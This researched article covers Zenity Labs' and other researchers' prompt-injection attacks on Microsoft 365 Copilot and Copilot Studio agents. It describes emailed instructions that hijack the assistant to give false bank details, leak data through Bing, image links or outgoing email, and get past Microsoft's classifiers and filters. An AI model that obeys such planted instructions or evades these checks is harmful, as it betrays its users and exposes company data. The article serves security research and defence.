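# Zenity's security research on Microsoft Copilot and enterprise AI agents

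## Zenity, Microsoft Copilot and prompt injection

Zenity is an Israeli company that sells security software for AI agents, which are language models connected to data and to tools they can use to take actions. Ben Kliger, its chief executive, and Michael Bargury, its chief technology officer, founded it in 2021. Its research team, Zenity Labs, attacks the assistants and agents that companies use and publishes the results. The team drew wide attention in August 2024 with attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's workplace assistant. Much of its work exploits language models' inability to reliably tell their user's instructions from those a stranger has written into an email or document, a weakness that other researchers had described first.

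### From low-code software to AI agents

Zenity's first product protected low-code software, the business applications and automations that employees build in a graphical editor with little or no programming. It had little to do with AI. Kliger and Bargury had worked together on security products at Microsoft, according to Calcalist's *Zenity raises $125 million Series C*. Kliger recalled in Globes' May 2026 profile, *Following in the footsteps of Wiz*, that he left Microsoft in 2021 and secured funding for the new company within a few months.

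The founders had noticed that low-code tools gave ordinary employees nearly as much power as developers, but without the training or a security team's review. When Zenity (2023) announced a $16.5 million funding round, it presented itself as a low-code security company and mentioned generative AI only as a further complication. Thirteen months later, with another $38 million raised, Zenity (2024) was calling itself "the leader in securing agentic AI". Kliger rejected the word "pivot" for this change, calling it a "natural progression" in M12's *Founders Feature* (2025), an interview on the website of Microsoft's venture fund. His description has some merit, since an employee who once connected a sales database to a small application can now connect it to an agent, often with tools from the same vendor.

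In August 2026 Zenity (2026) announced a $125 million funding round led by the investment firm Norwest. New investors included SoftBank Vision Fund 2, Hitachi Ventures and LG Technology Ventures. Calcalist put the company's total funding at about $185 million and reported that around $10 million of the new round went to employees and founders selling shares. Zenity then had more than 230 employees, with research and development in Tel Aviv and sales and operations run from New York. Kliger said annual revenue was in the tens of millions of dollars and had tripled in each of the previous two years. Gordon (2026) reported in *SoftBank, Hitachi, LG back Zenity’s $125 million Norwest-led round* that Kliger would not disclose the company's valuation or whether it was profitable.

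### Michael Bargury and the guest accounts

Bargury publicly presents much of the research. Before Zenity, he was a senior architect in the technology office of Microsoft's cloud security business, where he started several security products, according to his Dark Reading author biography, *Michael Bargury*. He also leads the low-code project at OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks. OWASP's low-code list has ten entries, starting with account impersonation and authorization misuse. Its main contributors include Bargury and employees of Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks, and Zenity supports the project.

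"All You Need Is Guest", Bargury's talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2023, was also about account impersonation and misused authorization. Companies often give suppliers and consultants guest accounts in their Microsoft 365 tenant, the part of Microsoft's service that holds one organisation's accounts and data. Guests should be able to open only what somebody has deliberately shared with them. Bargury explained on his blog, mbgsec (2024), how a guest could instead copy whole company databases.

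In Power Apps, Microsoft's low-code application builder, an employee can store a database login as a reusable "connection" and share it with colleagues. Some employees shared theirs with everyone, including guests. A Microsoft service kept the login secret but carried out database operations for anyone with access to the connection, so a guest could read the data without knowing the password. Licensing was supposed to keep guests out of Power Apps, but Microsoft's check accepted a licence from any tenant the person belonged to, including a free trial in a tenant that the attacker controlled. Bargury also released powerpwn, a tool that automates the search for overshared connections.

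The attack therefore needed a guest account in the target company and at least one careless employee there. Bargury stressed in The Register's *Microsoft 365 guest accounts + Power Apps = security nightmare* (2023) that the whole attack depended on user mistakes. If a company's policy blocked the relevant type of connection, the attacker also had to bypass the policy. Bargury asked the audience to trust that this was possible because he was not ready to publish the method. He told The Register that Microsoft was working to patch the policy bypasses and to stop guests from creating applications.

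In this attack, Microsoft's systems correctly identified the guest but still let them act with an employee's permissions, so nobody had to steal an employee's account. Copilot raises the same problem in a less familiar form, because it works with an employee's permissions while reading text written by outsiders.

### A researcher that sells the remedy

Zenity sells protection against the kinds of attack it publishes, and its executives are open about the connection. The lab's research "directly feeds back into our product", Kliger told Calcalist. In its October 2024 funding announcement, the company cited Bargury's Copilot research as a reason businesses need better security tools, and in its August 2026 announcement it listed several of the lab's attacks among its strengths.

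Zenity's demonstrations can be checked despite this interest. A vendor can try to reproduce an attack, and a fix from the vendor is good evidence that the problem was real. The interest matters more for how severe Zenity makes a problem sound and which remedy it recommends. In Zenity Labs' *Copilot Vulnerable to RCE* (2024), for example, Bargury complained that customers could not properly monitor Copilot without buying another Microsoft product, and he called for independent monitoring. Customers may well have reason to want such monitoring, which Zenity sells.

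The company's statistics call for more caution than its demonstrations. In July 2024, Zenity (2024) reported "upwards of 79,000" low-code and copilot applications per organisation, more than 60% of them with "serious" vulnerabilities. By October, the figure was nearly 80,000 for the average large enterprise, and over 62% had "some type of" vulnerability. The numbers barely changed, but the description of the vulnerabilities became much weaker, and Zenity did not explain either count.

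Zenity promises that its product will both understand what an agent intends and enforce hard boundaries, which are restrictions that ordinary code applies whatever the model attempts. A rule that an agent may never email an outside address holds every time. However, the product can be wrong when it judges that an action departs from the agent's purpose, and the August 2026 announcement gave no error rates.

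Microsoft, whose products Zenity has attacked most prominently, has also invested in Zenity and is its business partner. On 30 July 2024, about a week before Bargury's Copilot talks at Black Hat, Zenity announced an investment led by Microsoft's venture fund, M12, without stating the amount. Kliger said at the time that the two companies would work on a joint sales strategy. M12 confirms on its site that it backed Zenity. Zenity did not name M12 among the participants in its August 2026 round, so it is unclear whether the fund still holds its stake.

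As part of the partnership, Zenity (2025) announced in September 2025 that its software could run inside agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio and block suspicious actions before they finished. The announcement included a supportive statement from Shay Gurman, the Microsoft vice president responsible for Copilot Studio. Zenity therefore has a reason to make Microsoft's products look dangerous without Zenity's software, but also a reason to stay on good terms with Microsoft.

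### Two products with the Copilot name

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a ready-made assistant that employees use inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other programs to ask questions about their email, chats, calendar and files. Microsoft's *Copilot Studio overview* defines Copilot Studio as a "graphical, low-code tool for building agents and agent flows", which are automated sequences of steps. A company might use Copilot Studio to put a customer service agent on its website or to give Microsoft 365 Copilot a new ability, such as updating a customer record.

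Microsoft decides how Microsoft 365 Copilot searches, what it shows and which safeguards surround it. In Copilot Studio, many of these decisions are made by the person building the agent, who chooses its data and tools and may have no technical background. Zenity's security findings on Copilot Studio therefore involve customers' settings as well as Microsoft's design.

Microsoft also offers Copilot Chat, which is easy to confuse with the full assistant. Both use the same orchestrator, the part of an AI application that chooses which searches and tools to run for a request. But according to Microsoft's *Privacy and protections*, Copilot Chat cannot search a company's files, emails or chats on its own. Users have to supply that material themselves or use an agent that has access to it. An attack that depends on Copilot searching a victim's mailbox therefore does not necessarily work against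 Copilot Chat.

### The path of a request

If an employee asks Microsoft 365 Copilot how many vacation days the company allows, a language model cannot answer from its training because the policy is in a private document. The question first goes to the orchestrator, which Bargury describes as several components that put text into prepared templates, send it to a language model, and run ordinary program functions based on the model's reply. One function might search company data, and another might search the web.

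For the vacation question, Copilot searches the employee's Microsoft 365 data. Microsoft limits this search to material the employee already has permission to open, so Copilot should not reveal the chief executive's private files to a trainee. Microsoft calls this step grounding. The general name is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means finding relevant documents and adding them to the model's input before it answers.

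Copilot then combines the results with the employee's question. In Zenity Labs' *A Look Inside Microsoft Copilot’s RAG System*, researcher Tamir Ishay Sharbat describes the combined input as Microsoft's standing instructions to the assistant, followed by the question and then the retrieved files. The model uses this input to write an answer, which Copilot returns with references to its sources. For other requests, the model may call for a tool instead. Copilot can run another search, and if the employee's company has installed plugins, it may be able to send an email or change a record in another system.

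Sharbat wanted to know how the model could tell where the question ended and a file began. After tens of attempts at prompting Copilot to disclose its own input, Sharbat obtained what looked like the labels that Microsoft places around retrieved text. The labels were themselves text, in the same stream as everything else. The model could have invented them, but some of the output matched the real file's type and last-modified time, which makes pure invention unlikely.

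### How content becomes an instruction

Microsoft's permission check determines whether the employee may read a document, but does not cover who wrote it or why. An email from a stranger passes the check because it is in the employee's own inbox. If Copilot retrieves that email while answering a question, the stranger's words enter the model's input alongside Microsoft's instructions and the employee's request.

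This allows indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in content that a model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. The attacker never types anything into Copilot. When an employee asks an ordinary question and Copilot retrieves the attacker's message as relevant material, the model may act on the message instead of just reporting what it contains. Any search it runs as a result uses the employee's permissions, so a control that correctly keeps the attacker out of the company's files gives no protection.

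Engineers fixed some older versions of this problem by keeping commands and data apart. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) gives the example of the American telephone network, which once carried control signals on the same line as the caller's voice, so people could operate it by whistling the right tones. In the 1980s a new standard moved the control signals to a separate channel, and whistling stopped working. Similarly, in an SQL injection attack, text that a visitor types into a form becomes part of a database command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

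Language models have no equivalent separation. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that "under the hood of an LLM" there is only ever the "next token", the next fragment of text that the model predicts. The NCSC concluded that developers may never eliminate prompt injection as thoroughly as they can eliminate SQL injection. Developers can label untrusted text and train a model to disregard commands inside it, which lowers the odds of a successful attack, but the model learns only a tendency to disregard those commands and may still follow them. The surrounding software therefore matters a great deal, because a model that follows an injected command can do only what its tools and permissions allow.

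### The work that came before

In 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues gave the first academic account of indirect prompt injection in *Not What You've Signed Up For*. They showed that an attacker could steer an AI application without direct access to it by planting instructions in material the application would later retrieve. Their targets included Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot at the time. Researchers had therefore published the basic method and used it against a Microsoft product before Zenity studied Microsoft 365 Copilot.

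Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, did much to show how such an attack could extract data. He found, for example, that a hijacked assistant can leak private data by writing an image link into its answer. To display the image, the chat program requests it from the link's address, which can contain the data, so the data reaches the attacker's server without a click from the user. Bargury credited this work in his August 2024 article and recommended that developers stop their programs from displaying images and links freely.

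Rehberger also found an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot before Zenity's talk. In *Microsoft Copilot*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, he states that he reported parts of the attack to Microsoft in January 2024 and the complete version in February. A malicious email or shared document made Copilot search for more emails and documents without asking the user. The attack then prepared what Copilot found for exfiltration, the transfer of private data to a place the attacker can read. Rehberger waited for Microsoft's permission to publish, and his post appeared on 26 August 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Exposes User Data Risks*. Bargury had already presented Zenity's attacks at Black Hat by then, so the public learned of Zenity's work before Rehberger's.

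## How one message could take control of Microsoft 365 Copilot

Bargury presented "Living off Microsoft Copilot" at Black Hat in Las Vegas on 8 August 2024. He spent the first half of the talk on what intruders could do with Copilot after breaking into an employee's account. His slides then listed two things that Zenity's team had so far failed to do: get in from outside and get data out. In the second half, he showed how a single message from a stranger could do both.

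### What the attacker needs

Bargury divided the attack into a way in, a jailbreak and a way to cause harm. The way in could be an email, a Teams message or a calendar invitation. According to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, Copilot indexed every email in an inbox, whether or not the recipient opened it. Outsiders could also use Teams, which lets people message employees of other organisations. Copilot read these messages even if the recipient had not accepted them, and it did not distinguish an outside sender from a colleague with the same name.

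Besides reaching Copilot, the message needs a jailbreak, which is wording that gets a model to ignore its rules. Without one, Copilot might simply summarise the message. In this attack, the jailbreak had to override both Microsoft's standing instructions and the employee's question. Zenity's researchers developed it by trial and error on a separate copy of Copilot, so a real target would not have seen the failed attempts. Bargury considered this jailbreak nothing special. He wrote for Zenity Labs that if Microsoft blocked it, finding a replacement would take a few minutes on average and a few hours at most.

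Once the model follows the instructions in the message, the attacker can use Copilot's searches and any plugins the employee has switched on. The attacker also controls every word and citation in the answer.

### The comparison with remote code execution

Bargury called the attack "remote Copilot execution", after remote code execution, one of the most serious kinds of software flaw. In remote code execution, a program mistakenly runs data from an outsider as code, which then does something harmful. Copilot does not run the attacker's text as code, but it follows instructions and carries out operations. Bargury told Schwartz (2024), in *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers*, that this made the two attacks equivalent. He also classified the problem as a flaw in the application, because Microsoft had decided which data and tools to connect to the model.

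The comparison describes the route of the attack well, but it describes what the attacker gains less accurately. Injected code can usually do anything the program running it is allowed to do, whereas injected instructions are limited to the searches and tools Copilot offers, and the model might not follow them. The instructions also have no effect until the employee asks Copilot something that makes it retrieve the message. In two of Zenity's three demonstrations of an outside attack, the harm also depended on a person believing Copilot's answer and acting on it.

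### The false bank details

The best-known of these demonstrations involves a fictional supplier, TechCorp Solutions. The attacker emails an employee who is likely to pay TechCorp's invoices. Part of the email reads like an answer to a question about the supplier's bank details, but it gives the attacker's bank account instead. In the rest, the attacker instructs Copilot to rely only on this email and specifies how to cite its source.

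Later, the employee asks Copilot for TechCorp's bank details. Copilot searches the employee's data and finds the company's genuine files and the email, which closely matches the question. The email imitates the labels that Zenity's Sharbat found around retrieved text, so the model treats the attacker's words as an extract from a real document. It answers with the attacker's account number and cites a genuine file.

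The citation looks real because it links to a genuine source. Zenity Labs' *Phantom References in Microsoft Copilot* explains that the model writes only a numbered marker, which the chat program turns into a link to the item with that number among those Copilot has retrieved. Nothing in this process stopped the model from citing one of these items for a false statement. However, the attacker could not invent a source, because the numbers refer only to retrieved items. An employee who opened the cited file could therefore have noticed that it did not contain the attacker's account number.

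Zenity Labs' earlier *RAG Poisoning* describes a weaker version of the attack, in which a dishonest employee shares a document with a colleague, whose Copilot then names Sharbat as the next chief executive of Microsoft. The attacker needed an account in the company, and Copilot's citation led back to the culprit's file. The bank-details attack had neither weakness.

MITRE ATLAS lists the demonstration as "Financial Transaction Hijacking with M365 Copilot as an Insider". Its record breaks the attack into 14 steps, starting with the discovery that Copilot indexes unopened email. The last step, financial loss, happens only if the victim completes the transfer. MITRE classifies the case as an "Exercise" by researchers and has a separate "Incident" category for cases such as criminals' use of stolen AI accounts. According to Zenity Labs' *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated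 into MITRE ATLAS*, the case came out of a collaboration between Zenity and MITRE, so the record is not independent confirmation.

### Stealing data and sending users to a false site

Sharbat also demonstrated data theft. Willison (2024), in a blog post on the talk's published materials, notes that the attack began when the user asked Copilot to summarise an email. Instructions in the email made Copilot look for sensitive data and send it out through Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Microsoft allowed Copilot to access the internet only through Bing searches, and Copilot could read the search results but not open the websites. The attack worked within these limits. Turning off web search would have prevented this version of the attack.

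In the phishing demonstration by Zenity's Gal Malka, an employee asked Copilot an innocent question and received a link to the attacker's website. The site had to appear in Bing's results, according to The Stack's *Jailbreaking LLMs and abusing Copilot to “live off the land” of M365*. The employee also had to click the link, but it came from a trusted assistant rather than a stranger's email.

All three attacks depend mainly on the attacker guessing the general subject of the victim's question, though not its exact words. Bargury considered this very easy because Microsoft suggests questions to Copilot's users, and the first suggestion was to summarise their email. His argument is convincing for email summaries, but the bank-details attack is harder because the attacker has to know which supplier the company pays and reach an employee who will ask Copilot for the supplier's account number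 instead of looking it up elsewhere. However, an email costs almost nothing to send and can sit in the inbox until somebody asks the right question.

### What Copilot adds to a stolen account

Other demonstrations in the talk began with an account the attacker had already taken over. Bargury released a tool for such cases, called LOLCopilot, as part of his powerpwn toolkit. The name refers to "living off the land", in which intruders use software a company already has instead of bringing their own. Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* explains that the tool uses Copilot to find the account owner's closest collaborators, important documents and password-reset emails. It then automates spear phishing, or fraudulent email tailored to its recipient, by having Copilot find the owner's latest exchange with each collaborator and draft a reply in the owner's style.

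An intruder with the same account could do all of this by hand, but Copilot makes it faster and lets the intruder do it with less knowledge of the company. The tool worked with Copilot's default settings.

Two years later, the security company Barracuda tested a similar attack. The testers started with an ordinary employee's account and used Copilot to write the phishing email that led to the chief executive's, according to IDM's *Attackers Weaponise Copilot in Controlled Test*. Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026) describes how they then found a pending payment of $247,500 by asking Copilot a simple question from the chief executive's mailbox. Copilot also drafted a message asking the finance team to change the recipient's bank account. A defence against hidden instructions would have done little to stop the search, because Copilot was answering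 the person logged in to the account.

Sharbat's remaining demonstration concerned data protection. Companies can attach sensitivity labels such as "confidential" to their files. When Copilot cites a labelled file, its answer takes on the file's label. The label then appears in audit logs and can trigger data loss prevention (DLP) software, which restricts what people do with sensitive data. These safeguards depend on the citation, and Zenity had already shown that a user could manipulate Copilot's citations. Zenity described the result as reaching sensitive content "without leaving a trace". According to the slides, a simpler gap is that many files have no label and Teams messages never do.

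Fortune reported a more serious failure in *Microsoft's AI Copilot can be weaponized as an 'automated phishing machine'*. Lazzaro (2024) wrote that Bargury had made Copilot reveal information its user lacked permission to view. Zenity's list of demonstrations does not support this. It describes using an already compromised account to bypass DLP and Microsoft's labelling system. Access permissions determine whether an employee can open a file, while DLP and labels mostly govern and record what happens to it afterwards. Lazzaro, who followed the conference remotely through videos and slides, probably confused the two, since Zenity would be unlikely to leave a bypass of access permissions off its list.

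### Microsoft's response and the ten protections

Microsoft did not dispute the findings. In a statement that MITRE ATLAS quotes, the company said it was investigating the reports and continuously improving its systems, and it pointed customers to its security products but announced no specific fix. Lazzaro reported that Microsoft's head of AI incident detection and response said the company appreciated Bargury's work and was working with him on the problems. Bargury called the collaboration very positive, though it was still under way when he published his account on 14 August. In February 2026, Microsoft wrote that it was still adding protections against prompt injection to Copilot.

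Bargury also credited Microsoft with serious effort. His team counted ten security mechanisms in Copilot, which he said checked inputs, outputs and many of the steps between. The slides show, among others, a block on direct file uploads, a mechanism that deflects bad questions, another that ends conversations, a ban on links and images in answers, and the restriction to Bing.

A mechanism that deflects bad questions has to recognise them, so an attacker can keep rewording a message until it passes. The restriction to Bing applies whatever the message says, and Zenity had to work within it. Bargury proposed a rule closer to the Bing restriction, under which an email from a random outsider would not reach the model's input at all if Copilot could then go on to collect sensitive files. This would make Copilot somewhat less convenient, since people want it to summarise outside email.

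His main criticism was that customers could not see how Copilot worked. He called it a "black box" and its orchestrator a mystery, and said that other security companies had to reverse engineer the product to learn how to protect it. The data-protection demonstration lends some support to this complaint, because it showed a user reaching sensitive material without leaving the usual record. Zenity has a commercial interest here too, since its *Microsoft 365 Copilot* advertises this kind of monitoring. But a company could agree that better logs are needed without concluding that it needs Zenity to read them.

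### Later attacks on the same product

Bargury predicted that Microsoft would block particular attacks without ending the problem. Other researchers' work on Microsoft 365 Copilot can help test that prediction.

*ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the University of Texas at Austin, studied attacks by a dishonest employee. In its example, a saleswoman places a false sales report on the company's shared drive, and a sales director only has to ask Copilot about sales. When the report contained only false figures, the attack failed, because Copilot presented the false and genuine reports together with links to both. When the researchers added instructions to the false report, Copilot ignored the genuine one. They also found that instructions could stop Copilot from citing its source and that a deleted document could still affect its answers.

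The failed attempt supports Zenity's explanation because it separates the effect of the instructions from that of the false information. However, the ConfusedPilot research does not test an attack from outside the company. Infosecurity Magazine's *New ConfusedPilot Attack Targets AI Systems with Data Poisoning* identifies its lead researcher, Mohit Tiwari, as chief executive of the security company Symmetry Systems, which gives him a commercial interest in the subject. Microsoft has no publicly known patch specific to ConfusedPilot, and the researchers proposed general defences such as stricter access control.

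EchoLeak, which the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, was much closer to Zenity's attack. An outsider sent one email containing instructions for Copilot, which then collected internal data and sent it to the attacker. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, called it the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, meaning that the victim did not have to click anything or interact with the message. But Copilot retrieves email to answer questions, so the victim would still have had to ask one that brought up the attacker's message. TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first "zero-click" attack on an AI agent* more carefully described the theft as needing "(almost)" no user interaction. By that standard, Zenity's data-theft demonstration ten months earlier could fairly be described the same way, since its victim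 only asked for a summary.

Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft tried to fix it in April, found further problems in May and finished the work before Aim published in June. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reported that Microsoft rated the flaw critical. Microsoft said that no customers had been affected.

EchoLeak is strong evidence that the problem recurs. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. It also suggests that Microsoft's protections had made a complete attack laborious, since Aim spent about three months reverse engineering Copilot. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that the attack had to get past both Microsoft's prompt-injection classifier, a model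 meant to detect malicious instructions, and a filter that removed links. Bargury's estimate of minutes or hours covered only the jailbreak, and finding a way to get the data out can take far longer.

In March 2026, researchers at the security company Permiso found that an attacker could still use text in an email to manipulate Copilot's summaries for phishing. The weakness, described in *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot* (Underhill, 2026), was very similar to the one in Zenity's phishing demonstration 19 months earlier.

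SearchLeak, which the security company Varonis published in June 2026, instead required the victim to click a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The attack needed three flaws, which Taler (2026) describes in *SearchLeak*. First, Copilot's search page treated text in the link as instructions, so Copilot searched the victim's data without the victim typing anything. The browser then loaded an image from Copilot's unfinished answer before a safety filter had processed it. Finally, the browser's rules allowed images from Bing, and one of Bing's services could pass the stolen data to the attacker's server. Microsoft patched the chain of flaws and rated it critical.

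SearchLeak supports Bargury's prediction less directly than EchoLeak does. The instructions arrived through a link the victim clicked rather than a message Copilot retrieved on its own, and two of the three flaws were ordinary web bugs that programmers know how to fix. But Copilot again acted on a stranger's text with an employee's permissions, and the data again left through Bing.

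## Unsafe settings, hijacked agents and fixes in Copilot Studio

On 7 August 2024, the day before his talk on Microsoft 365 Copilot, Bargury gave one on Copilot Studio called *15 Ways to Break Your Copilot*. It follows two fictional employees of a large company. Jill, who works in finance, builds an agent to answer her colleagues' repetitive questions. Jack, the new head of security, discovers what her agent can do and eventually has a heart attack. Jill does nothing reckless and mostly accepts the options that Copilot Studio offers.

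The 15 risks in the talk have three main causes. One is that builders connect their agents to too much data, or to data they cannot trust. An agent linked to an internal website can read every page under that link, including pages that colleagues add later. If the website is public, a stranger may control what the agent reads. The agent's answers can also include passwords that a builder left in an automation.

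Another cause is that the model makes choices a programmer would normally make. It picks actions based on the descriptions builders write, so a badly worded description can lead it to pick the wrong action. By default, it also used the user's words to decide which database table to open. Copilot Studio could ask the user to confirm a destructive action, but only if the builder turned this feature on.

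The remaining risks concern who can use or edit an agent and whose permissions it has. The two most serious were agents that required no login and agents that acted with their builder's credentials.

### Agents without a login

Copilot Studio gives each new agent a demonstration web page where people can talk to it. At first, agents required no login unless their builders added one, so anyone who found the page could use the agent. Zenity (2024) accepted in its review of the conference that a company could safely leave an agent open to the public if it helped visitors use the company's website and had no connection to sensitive internal data.

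Builders could expose such data without realising it. When an employee opens a file on a company site, Microsoft's software checks that they have permission. But when a builder uploads a copy of the file to an agent, the agent can often reveal its contents without this check. Zenity Labs' *Agentic Recon* gives the example of a confidential document from a Fortune 500 company that the researchers found in a Copilot Studio agent.

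Bargury released a tool called CopilotHunter with the talk. It searches for open agents and queries them to learn what information they hold and what operations they can perform. Microsoft told The Register that Bargury's techniques required "prior compromise of a system or social engineering", according to PC Gamer's *Creating your own Microsoft Copilot chatbot is easy but making it safe*, but an attacker could get information from an open agent without either.

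### Agents that act as their builder

An agent that looks up customer records needs permission to read them. The builder can have it use the permissions of whoever is asking or the builder's own. If the agent uses the builder's permissions, a trainee who cannot open the sales database can get its data from an agent that a sales manager built. Bargury had presented much the same problem a year earlier with shared connections in Power Apps.

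If the agent also doesn't require a login, anyone on the internet can use the manager's access. Bargury called this combination "way overpermissioned" in Dark Reading's *Creating Insecure AI Assistants With Microsoft Copilot Studio Is Easy* (2024). It was easy to create by accident because using the builder's credentials was the default for many months, according to Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for 15 Ways to Break Your Copilot* (2024).

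### The new defaults and controls

Microsoft has changed both defaults. Bargury's slides show that by the time of his talk, new agents required users to log in through Teams, although he complained that the design practically encouraged builders to change this. Zenity Labs later reported that the default had become Entra ID, Microsoft's login system for organisations. In February 2026, Microsoft wrote that agents' tools used the user's credentials by default. The same article describes the builder's credentials as the default for "certain tools", so this change may be incomplete.

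Builders now see a warning if they set an agent to require no login or to use their own credentials. Administrators can ban agents without a login across the company, limit how widely employees share agents and restrict the use of builders' credentials. Zenity Labs recommended the ban in 2024, but warned that the policy system behind it was easy to bypass. PC Gamer noted that the new login default did not apply to agents built before the change.

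Someone with editing rights can still undo a safe setting. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that, in August and September 2025, Copilot Studio left no audit record when an editor removed an agent's login requirement or turned off its detailed activity log. An intruder with editing rights could have opened an agent to the public and taken its data almost unnoticed. Microsoft rated the problem "important" and fixed it by October. Datadog later found that Copilot Studio was again sometimes failing to record these changes, but Microsoft's engineers said in March 2026 that they could not reproduce the fault.

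### How many agents were open

Zenity Labs reported finding thousands of public Copilot Studio agents that it could explore. Its researchers predicted web addresses that agents were likely to have and checked which ones were real. The check found tens of thousands of agents, including some that required a login. Bargury told Dark Reading that his team had found "tens of thousands" of open agents, but Zenity Labs' own account supports only the smaller number.

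These figures don't cover all exposed agents, because the method misses those with unpredictable addresses. They also don't count data leaks. Zenity Labs stresses that a public agent is not necessarily a vulnerability, and it does not report how many of the agents held private information. The researchers contacted affected companies when they found clear exposure of sensitive data, but they could not always identify an agent's owner.

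Much larger figures also circulated. PC Gamer reported secondhand that the average large American enterprise had about 3,000 of these agents and that 63% of them were discoverable online, but Gestalt IT reported that Zenity had found 3,000 agents online in total. The closest figure from Zenity itself, on its product page *Microsoft Copilot Studio*, is that the average enterprise develops about 2,600 agents. Zenity does not explain that count, which covers agents built rather than agents exposed.

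The 63% figure has even less support. It resembles the 62% in CIO Influence's *Zenity Research Finds 62 Percent of Copilots and Low-Code Apps Contain Security*, but that figure is for vulnerable applications, not exposed agents. PC Gamer calculated that its figures would mean about 2,000 discoverable agents at the average Fortune 500 company. That is about a million across all 500, while Zenity found tens of thousands. The 3,000 and 63% figures are therefore best ignored.

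### The replica of McKinsey's agent

Agents built in Copilot Studio can also start work in response to an event, such as an incoming email. In October 2024, Microsoft published a video about one such agent, which the consulting firm McKinsey had built for customer service. According to *A Copilot Studio Story* (Sharbat, 2025), the agent reads customers' requests, looks up their previous work with the firm and chooses the most suitable consultant. It then emails the consultant the request and the relevant background, without involving another employee.

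Zenity's researchers built and attacked a simplified replica of McKinsey's agent. They did not test the original, which may have had protections that the video did not show, and they obtained no data belonging to McKinsey or its clients. The replica monitored an inbox that accepted email from anyone. It could read a file showing which employee managed each account, retrieve customer records from the sales database Salesforce, and send email.

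Posing as an outsider, the researchers first emailed the agent and got it to reply with the names of its files and tools. They used those names in two more emails. One got the agent to send them the whole account file, about ten rows, and the other got it to collect customer records from Salesforce and send those too. The agent had treated the text of a customer's email as instructions from its builder, and no ordinary code checked whether it was sending the records to an employee.

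This attack was fully zero-click. The email itself started the agent, so nobody at the company had to do anything, unlike in Zenity's attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Zenity's claim to have extracted the "entire CRM" (customer database) overstates the result. The agent sent dozens of records, as many as would fit in one email.

Zenity reported the problem to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft confirmed it in March, released a fix on 24 April and paid Zenity an $8,000 reward. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* (also the name of a wider set of attacks on several companies' agents) states that Microsoft rated the flaw critical. The rating applied to Copilot Studio, not McKinsey's agent. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025), an independent commentary, expresses instinctive suspicion of security researchers' reports but takes this one seriously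 because Microsoft did.

Microsoft did not explain how the fix worked. Zenity confirmed that its original messages no longer succeeded, and its tests suggested that Microsoft blocked them mainly with a prompt-injection classifier.

### The argument over classifiers

Zenity argued that this kind of fix could not last, because an attacker can express the same instructions in another tone, language or context. Its researchers compared the fix to adding one more malicious file to an antivirus program's list.

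Bargury had made this comparison in August 2024, when he urged companies to take "promptware" seriously. The term means content carrying malicious instructions for an AI system. He liked its similarity to "malware" because companies already accept that they must manage malware and cannot eliminate it. Security software has moved from recognising known malicious files to monitoring what programs do and stopping harmful behaviour. Bargury wanted companies to monitor AI applications in the same way, using software built with knowledge of the business systems those applications use. He thought scanning inputs and outputs for bad words would achieve little.

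The antivirus comparison is somewhat unfair to classifiers, which learn from examples and so can recognise some malicious messages that nobody has seen before. Zenity also takes classifiers more seriously than its argument suggests, since Zenity Labs lists research on improving them as well as evading them.

But classifiers make mistakes, and an attacker can keep trying. Suppose a classifier missed one malicious email in a hundred and each attempt was independent. An attacker who sent 200 different emails would have an 87% chance of getting at least one through. In practice the attempts would not be independent, and a run of failures might alert the company. Still, an error rate that would be excellent for a spam filter could be far too high for an agent with access to a customer database.

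The April 2025 fix stopped the messages Zenity had reported. Zenity insisted that others would work, but its article did not demonstrate one. Other researchers have provided better evidence that attackers can get past Microsoft's defences. EchoLeak got past Microsoft's classifier in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes a further chain of flaws in Microsoft's Copilot products, which Microsoft has since patched. Skilled researchers continued to find ways to steal data. It is harder to know how often Microsoft's defences stop less skilled attackers, because researchers seldom publish their failures.

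### Hard boundaries and layers of defence

A hard boundary, such as ordinary code that blocked email to anyone outside the company, could have protected the replica even after the attacker had fooled the model. The agent could still have done its job, which was to forward requests to colleagues. Zenity advised specifying which addresses could trigger the agent. That would suit an internal agent, but a customer service agent has to accept messages from people the company does not yet know.

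An agent that has to reply to customers is harder to restrict. Allowing it to answer only the person who wrote to it would not have stopped this attack, because that person was the attacker. The company would have to limit the data instead, for example by letting the agent retrieve only records from the sender's account. Bargury acknowledged that safer designs make AI applications less useful. Adir Gruss of Aim Security, which found EchoLeak, told Fortune (2025) that developers would need either ad hoc controls or a new design that separated instructions from data more clearly.

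Microsoft responds by combining several defences. Copilot Studio scans users' messages and other input for signs of prompt injection, and Microsoft Defender, the company's security software, can inspect an agent's actions and block them before they finish. Administrators can also restrict an agent's email tools, and builders can require a person to approve risky operations. This approach is sound because one defence may work where another fails. Scanning gives some protection to an agent whose builder never thought about attackers, and a restriction on email recipients still holds if the scan misses an attack.

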